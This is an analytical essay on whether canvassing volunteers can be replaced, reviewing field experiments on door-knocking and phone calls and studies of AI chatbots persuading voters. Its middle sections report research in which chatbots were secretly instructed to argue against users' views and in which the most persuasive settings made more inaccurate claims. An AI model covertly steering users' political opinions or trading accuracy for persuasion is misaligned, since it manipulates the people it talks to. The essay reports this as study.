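Door-to-door canvassing seems to have changed many more votes in France. In 2012 the Socialist Party, whose candidate was François Hollande, sent about 80,000 volunteers to knock on five million doors. The economist Vincent Pons helped to organise the campaign as an experiment, randomly choosing which of the most promising precincts the volunteers would visit. Because he randomised whole precincts, he could use official results instead of relying on surveys.

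Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, found that the visits raised Hollande's share of the vote but not turnout. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, they added 3.24 points to his share in the first round and 2.75 in the second, and these gains came from right-wing candidates. The Journalist's Resource notes that Pons was surprised turnout did not rise, because the party had told its canvassers to concentrate on left-wing people who did not usually vote. Two years later, the Socialists' share in the European elections was still 0.37 points higher in the precincts that canvassers had visited.

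Pons calculated that the visits accounted for a quarter of Hollande's margin in the second round. The margin was about 1.14 million votes, so the visits added roughly 285,000 to it, or one for every 18 doors. In an American general election, a canvasser who reaches 25 to 30 per cent of households needs to knock on 110 to 130 doors to produce an additional voter. The comparison slightly overstates the French volunteers' advantage, because converting one of Nicolas Sarkozy's voters changed the margin by two.

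The result depends on the 791 of 3,260 territories where canvassers kept to the list of precincts. Elsewhere they visited precincts that were supposed to be left alone, or skipped ones they were supposed to visit. When Pons included every territory, he found no significant effect on anything. That would be expected if the two groups of precincts had received much the same treatment, but the 791 territories may also have had better organisers, whose results other places could not repeat. The party had little authority over its local volunteers, and volunteers can ignore instructions for reasons unrelated to policy.

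Canvassing was rare in France, where the law gives candidates equal time on television and radio, so a canvasser's visit was more of a novelty there than in Ohio. Both sides later adopted the method. If it worked because it was new, later campaigns should have gained less from it.

### Longer conversations

Most canvassers deliver a short message and move on. In "deep canvassing", a canvasser asks open questions, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with the voter, usually for ten minutes or more. The first published study of the method, from 2014, was fraudulent. Broockman and Kalla, then graduate students, exposed the fraud after failing to repeat the experiment, and went on to run their own trial in Miami, as INDY Week recounts. They invited 68,000 voters to take a survey and randomly assigned 1,825 people to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling.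 The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice against them, and the effect was still there three months later.

They repeated this in 2018 with 230 canvassers in seven places, adding immigrants' rights as a subject, and the effects again lasted for months, according to Blue State, a campaign agency. One of these experiments removed the exchange of stories and kept the arguments, which had no effect on their own.

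These trials measured prejudice and policy opinions, and a voter can become friendlier to immigrants without changing party. Deep canvassing is also slow. A canvasser who spends ten minutes or more on each conversation can have at most four or five an hour, allowing for walking and unanswered doors, so each conversation has to have a much larger effect than a standard visit to be worth the time.

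### Does the human have to be a volunteer?

In general elections, a phone conversation with a volunteer adds three times as many voters as one with a paid caller. These figures come from separate sets of experiments, so some of the gap may reflect differences between groups that recruit volunteers and groups that hire a firm. Nickerson compared the two kinds of caller directly in 2004, when the Youth Vote Coalition assigned young voters to receive a call from a volunteer, a call from a professional, both or neither. *Finite Population Inference for Factorial Designs and Panel Experiments with Imperfect Compliance* (2026) reanalyses data on 26,974 of these voters. Both kinds of call raised turnout, and a second call added less than the first.

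Nickerson argued that the quality of the conversation matters more than who pays for it. Commercial firms make money by getting through their lists quickly, so their callers often sound rushed. According to The American Prospect (2008), Gerber and Green had also noticed that phone banks did well when the volunteers were enthusiastic and chatty. On this view, a campaign that paid callers to take their time would lose little by doing without volunteers.

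Paid canvassers can be effective. Working America's paid canvassers raised turnout by nearly 2 points among the people they reached in North Carolina in 2016, 43 per cent more than Kalla and Broockman had expected from the average result. The same organisation produced the 11-point gain in Philadelphia. Mann and Haenschen could not separate paid from unpaid canvassers in the pooled data, so volunteers may still have a modest advantage.

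Paying canvassers might still matter if voters notice it. *What Persuades Voters?* describes an experiment in a 2010 American local election in which in-person contact with the candidate won votes, apparently because the time it took was a credible sign of the candidate's quality. A volunteer who gives up a Saturday may give a weaker sign of the same kind, and a hired canvasser or a machine would not. The experiment tested only candidates, though, and Cantoni and Pons's results show that effort alone is not enough. Italian candidates who knocked on doors did not raise turnout, and the votes they gained came from other candidates on their own party's list.

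Contact from friends and neighbours seems to raise turnout more than contact from strangers. Gerber and Green called canvassing by friends and neighbours "the gold-standard mobilization tactic". Betsy Sinclair and colleagues compared canvassers who lived near the voters with canvassers from elsewhere, and the local ones raised turnout more. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the makers of a phone app called Outvote varied at random which friends its users texted about voting. Aaron Schein and colleagues estimated that a friend's text raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, though the plausible range is wide, from 1 to 15 points. The comparable figure for a stranger's text was 0.22 points in the pooled general-election data.

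Green and McClellan (2020), in *Turnout Nation*, studied 43 "captains" in four states who listed people they knew. The researchers randomly chose half of the people on each list, and the captains urged them to vote, often several times and in live conversation. Green and McClellan called this a "supertreatment" because it combines a personal relationship with repeated contact. The experiment is a fair test of what a committed friend can do, but it cannot separate the effect of the friendship from that of the repeated contact.

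People who are asked to contact their friends may not do it properly. *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024) describes a trial in which volunteers at busy sites signed up people who promised to remind up to five friends to vote. Sending these people a reminder of their promise had a negligible effect on their own turnout or their friends' turnout.

These results matter for volunteers' leverage because a voter's friend or relative is much harder for a campaign to replace than a canvasser. A campaign that relied on volunteers' own contacts would therefore have more reason to keep each volunteer happy. But a volunteer's list of friends is short and may include few people who need persuading to vote.

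### What an hour of canvassing is worth

The experiments allow a rough calculation of what volunteers contribute:

votes per hour = conversations per hour × extra votes per conversation

A canvasser in the six-city trials had about eight conversations an hour in Bridgeport and Columbus, according to a passage from the study that Voter Gravity's *In The Trenches* (2014) reproduces. Mann and Haenschen's estimate for a general election is 3.05 extra voters for every 100 conversations. So

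8 × 0.0305 = 0.244 votes per hour

and 1,000 votes take 1,000 ÷ 0.244, or about 4,100 hours. At $16 an hour, the wage that Gerber and Green assumed in their early handbook, the campaign could buy those hours for about $66,000, or $66 a vote. A more realistic wage today might be $25, which gives about $102,000.

The number of conversations an hour makes a large difference. In Raleigh and St Paul, where canvassers went to each door in pairs, the rate was only five, compared with the 12 assumed in the handbook.

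| Conversations per hour | Votes per hour | Hours for 1,000 votes | Cost at $16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 6,600 | $105,000 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 4,100 | $66,000 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 2,700 | $44,000 |

Current campaigns may do worse than any of these. Swing Left gives each volunteer about 40 doors in a shift, which at the usual contact rates produces 10 to 12 conversations and adds about a third of a vote. If a shift lasts three hours, 1,000 votes take between 8,000 and 10,000 hours. All of these figures depend on the campaign knocking only on its own supporters' doors. If one in five of the people it brings out votes for the other side, the net gain falls by 40 per cent.

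The handbook's own estimate of $19 a vote was based on one vote for every 14 conversations, but the newer figure for general elections is one for every 33. A leader who relied on the first experiments would have thought her volunteers more than twice as productive as they probably were, and might have conceded more to them.

Whether 1,000 votes matter depends on the contest. In 2024, about 800 votes decided a U.S. House seat in Iowa. Winning that many votes would take about 3,300 hours of canvassing at eight conversations an hour, which a few hundred volunteers could do in a month of weekends. Trump won Pennsylvania that year by about 120,000 votes. Closing that gap would have taken nearly half a million hours, even if later conversations were as effective as the first ones.

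This limits volunteers' bargaining power, since a leader has no reason to make a concession that costs more than buying the same votes elsewhere. With paid canvassers at $16 an hour, volunteers who bring in 1,000 votes can ask for concessions worth at most $66,000. If a hired canvasser does the job equally well, an hour of a volunteer's time is worth exactly the hourly wage to the leader, however many votes it wins. When canvassing works unusually well, as it did in Philadelphia, hired canvassers also win more votes per hour, so each vote costs less. Volunteers can ask for more than the wage only where they do something that paid workers cannot, such as contacting their own friends.

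Texting strangers costs much less per vote than canvassing, but it wins few votes. At an assumed price of 4 cents a message, it costs about $18 a vote. A candidate with 200,000 likely supporters in her district can expect only about 440 votes from texting all of them once, and later messages will add fewer. Once she has used the cheap methods, she has to win further votes through conversations, and the price of those conversations limits the volunteers' influence over her. Software that could hold the conversations would lower that limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 study, is relevant here because it compared an AI system with a professional canvassing firm.

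In Britain, where campaigns may not pay canvassers, a leader has to compare her volunteers with mail, advertising and whatever else the law allows. Elsewhere, a campaign's budget limits how many volunteers it can replace with paid canvassers. Replacing 10,000 volunteers who each give ten hours would cost $1.6 million at $16 an hour, which a Senate candidate who raises $50 million could easily afford. A city council candidate with $20,000 could pay for 1,250 hours, which would gain about 300 votes but use the whole budget.

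## Experiments with AI: can it do a volunteer's persuading, and will voters accept it?

In online experiments, AI systems holding political conversations change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do when both have to type. A campaign that could buy such conversations cheaply would have less reason to please its volunteers. But the researchers paid nearly all the participants to chat, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will talk to a machine without being paid. Voters may also think worse of a campaign that uses AI this way.

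### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at first 26.5 points. In a follow-up with one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

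People who chatted with a model changed their minds 41 to 52 per cent more than people who read a 200-word message written by the same model. The chatbots did best when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Telling them to use the methods of deep canvassing worked less well than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. This is surprising after the Miami experiment, and it suggests that a machine may not persuade the way a good canvasser does.

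In the most persuasive settings, about 30 per cent of the chatbot's checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. A candidate who used such a system would have to answer for what it told voters.

Giving the model personal information about the voter added less than half a point on average. Personal information seemed to help more in an earlier, much smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. People debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4, and GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent when it had personal details such as the other person's age and politics.

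Campaigns do not need the biggest models to persuade voters. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and had a second system pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A city council candidate could therefore have a persuasive chatbot almost as easily as a presidential candidate.

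Most of these experiments concern policies, but Hause Lin and colleagues tried the harder task of changing people's views of a presidential candidate. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the gain remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. Lin's team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

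David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from video advertisements. The effect does not mean that 2 or 3 voters in every 100 changed sides, because someone who moves from 10 to 20 on the scale will probably still vote the same way.

In Massachusetts, a similar chatbot shifted opinion on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. AI, like human canvassers, therefore seems to change few minds once voters have picked a side.

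### AI against canvassers and debaters

Whether AI can replace volunteers depends on how persuasive it is compared with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an experiment in which British participants discussed one of ten policy statements by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

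| Human persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 ordinary people, tournament winners and debaters did better than the AI's average.

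The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether the AI or a debater made the claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

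This makes the experiment a good guide to text banking but a poorer one to phone calls and canvassing. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at roughly 150, so a volunteer on the phone can say far more than they could. An AI caller would need about two minutes to read out one of its 294-word replies, and few voters would listen that long. The AI's lead might shrink or vanish in speech. The researchers did not test this, but they cite recent work in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so a human face and voice may not help volunteers much.

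Because AI is cheaper than volunteers, it only has to persuade as well as they do to replace them, so an AI that ties with coached champion debaters is already good enough for text conversations between strangers. The researchers caution that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the voter knows and trusts, such as a friend who volunteers.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that used AI to persuade would still have to do it close to the election, when other campaigns are competing for the same voters' attention.

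### Getting people to act

A method that changes people's opinions may do little to get them to vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat about something non-political, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

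The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts was the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. A version that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters.

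In the final two weeks of a campaign, volunteers look for people who already agree but have not acted. If AI can get these people to act, it can do a more valuable part of the volunteer's job than the opinion experiments suggest. But signing a petition is much easier than voting, because it takes a minute at a computer the person is already using, while a voter may have to remember a conversation for days and then make a trip.

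AI also outperformed the fundraising canvassers at getting people to act. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect of either the canvassers or AI on what people gave.

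### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked whether a campaign would save money by using chatbots. They began with two survey experiments. In the first, 5,198 people either chatted with an AI model, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The chatbot moved people by 0.36 on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared the chatbot with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the advertisements did at least as well.

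These chatbots only tied with a video, while the AI in the debating experiment beat champions. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues based the chatbots' instructions on training materials for canvassers, with an emphasis on listening and building rapport. The chatbots typically wrote about 260 to 280 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the debating AI wrote in a single reply.

They then estimated the cost of each persuaded voter:

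cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their minds

A YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip cost about 5 cents per viewing in the 2024 campaign. In the first survey experiment, the video produced a lasting shift of about 5 percentage points in support for the policy. Chen and colleagues assumed that the real effect would be only 1 per cent as large, or 0.05 points, because people watch advertisements less attentively at home than in a paid study. At that rate, persuading one person costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100.

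To find out what it costs to get people to start a conversation with a chatbot, the researchers advertised one on Meta's platforms, first with no reward and then with a $1 payment. They also measured the cost on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
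| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on an uneven assumption, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They cut the video's effect to a hundredth but kept all of the chatbot's. The 12 academics and campaign professionals they consulted gave a median estimate that 14 per cent of the video's effect would survive outside the survey. At that rate, the advertisement would persuade 0.7 per cent of viewers and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. However, they used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and a more persuasive chatbot would cost less per persuaded voter.

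The term "persuaded voter" also overstates what the study measured, which was support for an immigration policy. Support for a presidential candidate would move less, so each persuaded voter would cost more.

The study compared chatbots with advertisements and did not include canvassers, but its figures allow a rough comparison with canvassing. A canvasser paid $16 an hour who has eight conversations an hour costs $2 per conversation. The chatbot conversations cost between $2.39 and $3.68 each, of which about 5 cents was for computing and nearly all the rest was for recruiting participants. On these figures, software makes the conversation itself almost free, but the campaign still has to pay for the voter's attention, which a volunteer gets by walking up to the door.

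### Voters have to agree to talk

Chen and colleagues drew on the political scientist John Zaller's argument that a message has to reach people before they can accept or reject it. Survey experiments guarantee that it reaches them, but in the unpaid Meta trial and its paid successor, few of the people who saw an advertisement talked to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the paid version, 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculated that if half of all American adults saw the same advertisement and responded in the same way, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. They thought that even this might be too high, because people tend to trust a university's advertisements more than other organisations'. Prolific, with about 110,000 active American users, would yield only 5,500 votes.

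Text messages produced a similar rate in a real election. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a Democratic-aligned group used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. According to Deseret News (2026), texts to more than a million voters led to just over 10,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred voters. A partner in a firm that sells the service put the response rate higher, at 5 to 10 per cent, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, but a reply may not lead to a conversation.

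At the Wisconsin rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would have about 1,000 AI conversations. If each conversation raised turnout as much as a volunteer's phone call does in a general election, together they would add about 23 voters. Volunteers who phoned the same 100,000 people would reach at least ten times as many of them and add 230 to 270 voters.

The campaign could text many more people with AI, but at 4 cents a text, the price assumed earlier, the hundred texts it takes to get one conversation cost $4. That is about the same as the chatbot conversations from Meta and somewhat more than a conversation with a paid canvasser. If these figures hold, AI has not yet made political conversations much cheaper, and volunteers have lost little of the bargaining power that conversations give them. AI phone calls could change that if people stay on the line, because the conversation starts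 as soon as a voter answers and the call costs very little. In Britain, where paid canvassing is illegal, even a $4 conversation could be worth buying.

Millions of people talk to chatbots about things other than politics, and an AI company might try to add political arguments to those conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 registered voters to use it for eight weeks. Some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

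One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved it by 0.034. A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted opinion by about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1.

The hidden version raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news to the platform to help it come up. Those who did encounter it changed their minds much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Participants who had the hidden version were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

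Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. Because voters seldom bring up elections themselves, a campaign cannot count on them coming to it and has to interrupt them, as volunteers do.

### What voters think of being contacted by a machine

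Voters might talk to a campaign's AI and still resent the campaign for using it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied this in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, a preregistered experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to have a conversation. The researchers randomly varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would do the talking, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. About 450 people in each country read each of the four versions.

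Participants rated the contact from 1 to 7 on six measures. The table shows how much each measure changed when the campaign used AI instead of a human, and when it tried to persuade instead of inform. An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Measure | AI, US | AI, UK | Persuading, US | Persuading, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
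| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

People judged AI outreach worse than human outreach on five of the six measures in both countries. AI did not change the sixth, willingness to take part, in either country. Most of the penalties are moderate, at about half a point or less on a seven-point scale. The penalty for the organisation is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the size of the effect one open conversation had on views of basic income.

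Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to object most strongly to AI when it was trying to persuade them. They found no sign of this in the United States. In the United Kingdom, using AI did less additional damage on some measures when the campaign was trying to persuade, perhaps because people already disliked persuasion so much that using AI hardly mattered. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to the AI than to a human, so some voters who would avoid a canvasser might answer a chatbot.

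The participants judged contact that was only described to them. Someone who objects to AI outreach in a survey may still reply to a text without thinking about it, and someone who says they would take part may ignore the message. The described campaign also opposed the participant on an issue they cared about, and a campaign's own supporters may be more forgiving.

People can disapprove of AI and still find it convincing. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which AI-written messages moved opinions on policy by about 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not a label identified AI as the author. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the label believed it. Participants in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still succeeded, according to Nature Asia (2025). Suspected bias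 may weaken persuasion more than knowing that AI is involved. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics when people had reason to think it politically biased. A candidate's own chatbot is openly on one side, so this effect may be stronger for it than for the neutral-looking chatbots in most experiments.

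A leader therefore has some reason, though a limited one, to keep using people even if machines persuade just as well. She will accept the damage to her reputation if it loses her fewer votes than the AI gains. None of these experiments measured that trade-off in votes. Her opponents can also use AI, and if voters come to expect it from everybody, using it will do little harm to any single candidate.

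### Turnout is still untested

Most of these experiments measure the opinions of paid participants, usually within minutes of the conversation. A campaign needs to know whether people it contacts uninvited will vote. Nobody seems to have published a field trial in which a campaign randomly assigned voters to hear from an AI caller or texter and then checked official records to see who voted. The petition experiments come closest, but their participants had agreed to take part beforehand. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas tested during the 2024 election. Users rated it accurate and unbiased, but a guide helps people who look for information, while a canvasser also reaches people who don't.

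Low reply rates make it almost impossible to run the obvious trial, in which a campaign texts half of its list and compares turnout between the halves. Suppose one in a hundred people texted has a conversation, and each conversation raises turnout by about 2.3 percentage points, as much as a volunteer's call. Turnout among everyone texted would then rise by only 0.023 points, and the trial would need about 75 million voters in each half to detect that reliably.

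A trial could avoid this by using a method from some canvassing experiments. The AI would talk about voting with a random half of the people who reply and about something else with the rest. If about half of these people would vote anyway, the campaign would need roughly 15,000 conversations to detect the same effect. At the Wisconsin reply rate, it would have to text 1.5 million people, which would cost about $60,000 at 4 cents a text.

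## AI in real campaigns, 2023 to 2026: which volunteer work has been replaced

Campaigns began using AI to contact voters before anyone had tested whether it raises turnout. By the end of 2026, software was answering voters' text messages in dozens of American campaigns, a job that volunteers used to do. It had taken over much less of the phone calling, and people still knocked on doors. Most campaign professionals who used AI used it for office work that volunteers had rarely done.

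### Office work and voter contact

The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), found that 64 per cent of Republican consultants and 49 per cent of Democratic ones used AI every day, up from 44 and 28 per cent a year earlier. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* attributed the Democrats' caution to worries about privacy and jobs. The Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini.

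These figures are weak evidence about volunteers, because only 13 per cent of the consultants worked in field or grassroots campaigning and 12 per cent in telephone contact. When asked how AI had helped them most, 38 per cent chose drafting proposals and internal documents, and 37 per cent chose summarising research and news. Only 13 per cent actively used AI agents, which carry out several steps of a job without a person directing each one.

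A smaller survey separates office work from voter contact more clearly. Anchor Change, a consultancy run by former Meta executive Katie Harbath, and three partners surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May 2026. The table gives their answers. The figure for advertisements comes from *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026).

| Use of AI | Share of respondents |
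|---|---|
| Research | 65% |
| Monitoring the news | 64% |
| Drafting text | 59% |
| Making advertisements | 53% |
| Analysing voter data | 23% |
| Targeting voters | 22% |
| Chatbots or automatic replies to voters | 18% |

Only the last row describes a job that volunteers do, and it represents about 12 people. They answered an online survey run by people who write newsletters about campaigning and technology, so they may well be keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

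Campaign spending records also suggest modest use. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). OpenAI's largest political customer was the Republican National Committee, which had spent about $9,700, enough for some 600 hours of canvassing at $16 an hour. Consultants told the Post that the records understate how many campaigns use AI, partly because voters distrust messages they know AI wrote.

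The most visible use of AI in 2026 was in advertising. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, noted that many of the ads did not disclose that AI had made them. After the election, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, whose party had just lost heavily, thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Volunteers never made television advertisements, so these ads could weaken volunteers' position only by winning votes for less money than volunteers do, and there is no sign of that yet.

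### Phone calls

In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat who wanted to challenge the Republican congressman Scott Perry in Pennsylvania, became the first candidate to phone voters with AI that could hold a conversation. The software, Ashley, came from the London start-up Civox and could speak more than 20 languages. It made thousands of calls to likely primary voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023). Sifry reported that Civox expected to make tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of 2023, and soon more than 100,000.

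Daniels lost the primary in April 2024. Nobody compared voters who received a call with similar voters who did not, so her defeat does not show whether the calls worked. She was an underdog and hoped the software would let her reach more people. The software probably made calls that she could not have found enough volunteers to make, in which case nobody lost any leverage over her.

Indian parties used AI calls on a far larger scale in the 2024 general election. One of the country's largest business messaging companies told WIRED that campaigns had made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Typically, a copy of a politician's voice greeted the voter by name and asked for support. Many of these calls were more like personalised recordings than the conversations a volunteer would have.

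The Indian calls also gave voters the apparent attention of the politician, which volunteers never could. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party kept its *panna pramukhs*, local workers who each look after the few dozen voters on one page of the electoral roll, so AI calls seem to have added to the party's contact with voters without replacing its workers. Nobody has measured, though, how much telephoning those workers gave up.

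In the United States, progress after the Daniels campaign was slower than Civox had predicted. Axios reported that in April 2026, more than two years later, a Republican operative described AI agents that try to persuade voters by phone as still "on the horizon".

One congressional campaign in the California primary that June may have gone further. Higher Ground Labs (2026) reported that two engineers on the campaign built their own software for canvassing, phone banking, events and analysis. The campaign used it to knock on more than 500,000 doors and make 1.5 million calls, at roughly a quarter of the usual cost per call. Higher Ground Labs invests in AI tools for Democratic campaigns, so it has a financial interest in such successes.

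The company did not specify whether people or software spoke to voters on those calls. If volunteers did, they would have worked nearly 19,000 shifts at the NAACP's rate of about 80 calls a shift, or somewhat fewer with an automatic dialler, and the campaign would have depended heavily on them. If software did, this would be by far the largest known replacement of phone volunteers in an American campaign.

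The low cost doesn't show whether volunteers were replaced. Volunteers are unpaid, so a campaign that relies on them pays mainly for phone charges and dialling software. Engineers who wrote their own dialler could have cut that bill without replacing anybody who talked to voters.

### Text messages

In an ordinary text bank, volunteers send the opening message to a list of voters and then answer the replies. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that in campaigns using AI, a person still writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter responds.

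In campaign texting, answering replies was the step that needed many people. Andrew Missey, who builds AI tools for campaigns, describes a campaign that texts 100,000 people and gets 20,000 replies in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026). He argues that sending the messages is easy, but that without AI the campaign would need a large team to answer the replies.

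Tom Carroll, chief executive of the texting company Convos, told NPR that he was offering campaigns "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", one that replies within 30 seconds in any language. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about 50 by July 2026. A rival, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts, the same rate as in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election.

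Vector's 30,000 conversations replaced roughly 2,500 hours of volunteer work, or about 830 three-hour shifts, if each would have taken a volunteer five minutes. That is a lot of work for a small campaign, but volunteers covering 40 doors per shift would have needed 12,500 shifts to reach the 500,000 doors in California.

Volunteers would not always have done the work that AI now does. In Wisconsin, the political action committee Defend Our Courts hired Convos for less than three weeks of texting, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Such a committee would probably otherwise have paid a firm to send one-way texts, or sent none.

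Even a candidate who dislikes AI may decide that he needs it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people did not want. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), published four days before the election, he called using the chatbots probably the most complicated decision of his campaign and said he wanted people to feel that someone was listening to them.

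Parsi had a principled reason not to use AI, and probably supporters who agreed with him, but he used it anyway. This suggests that a leader's scruples will not protect volunteers from being replaced for long, although a candidate in a safe Democratic seat with plenty of volunteers might have decided differently.

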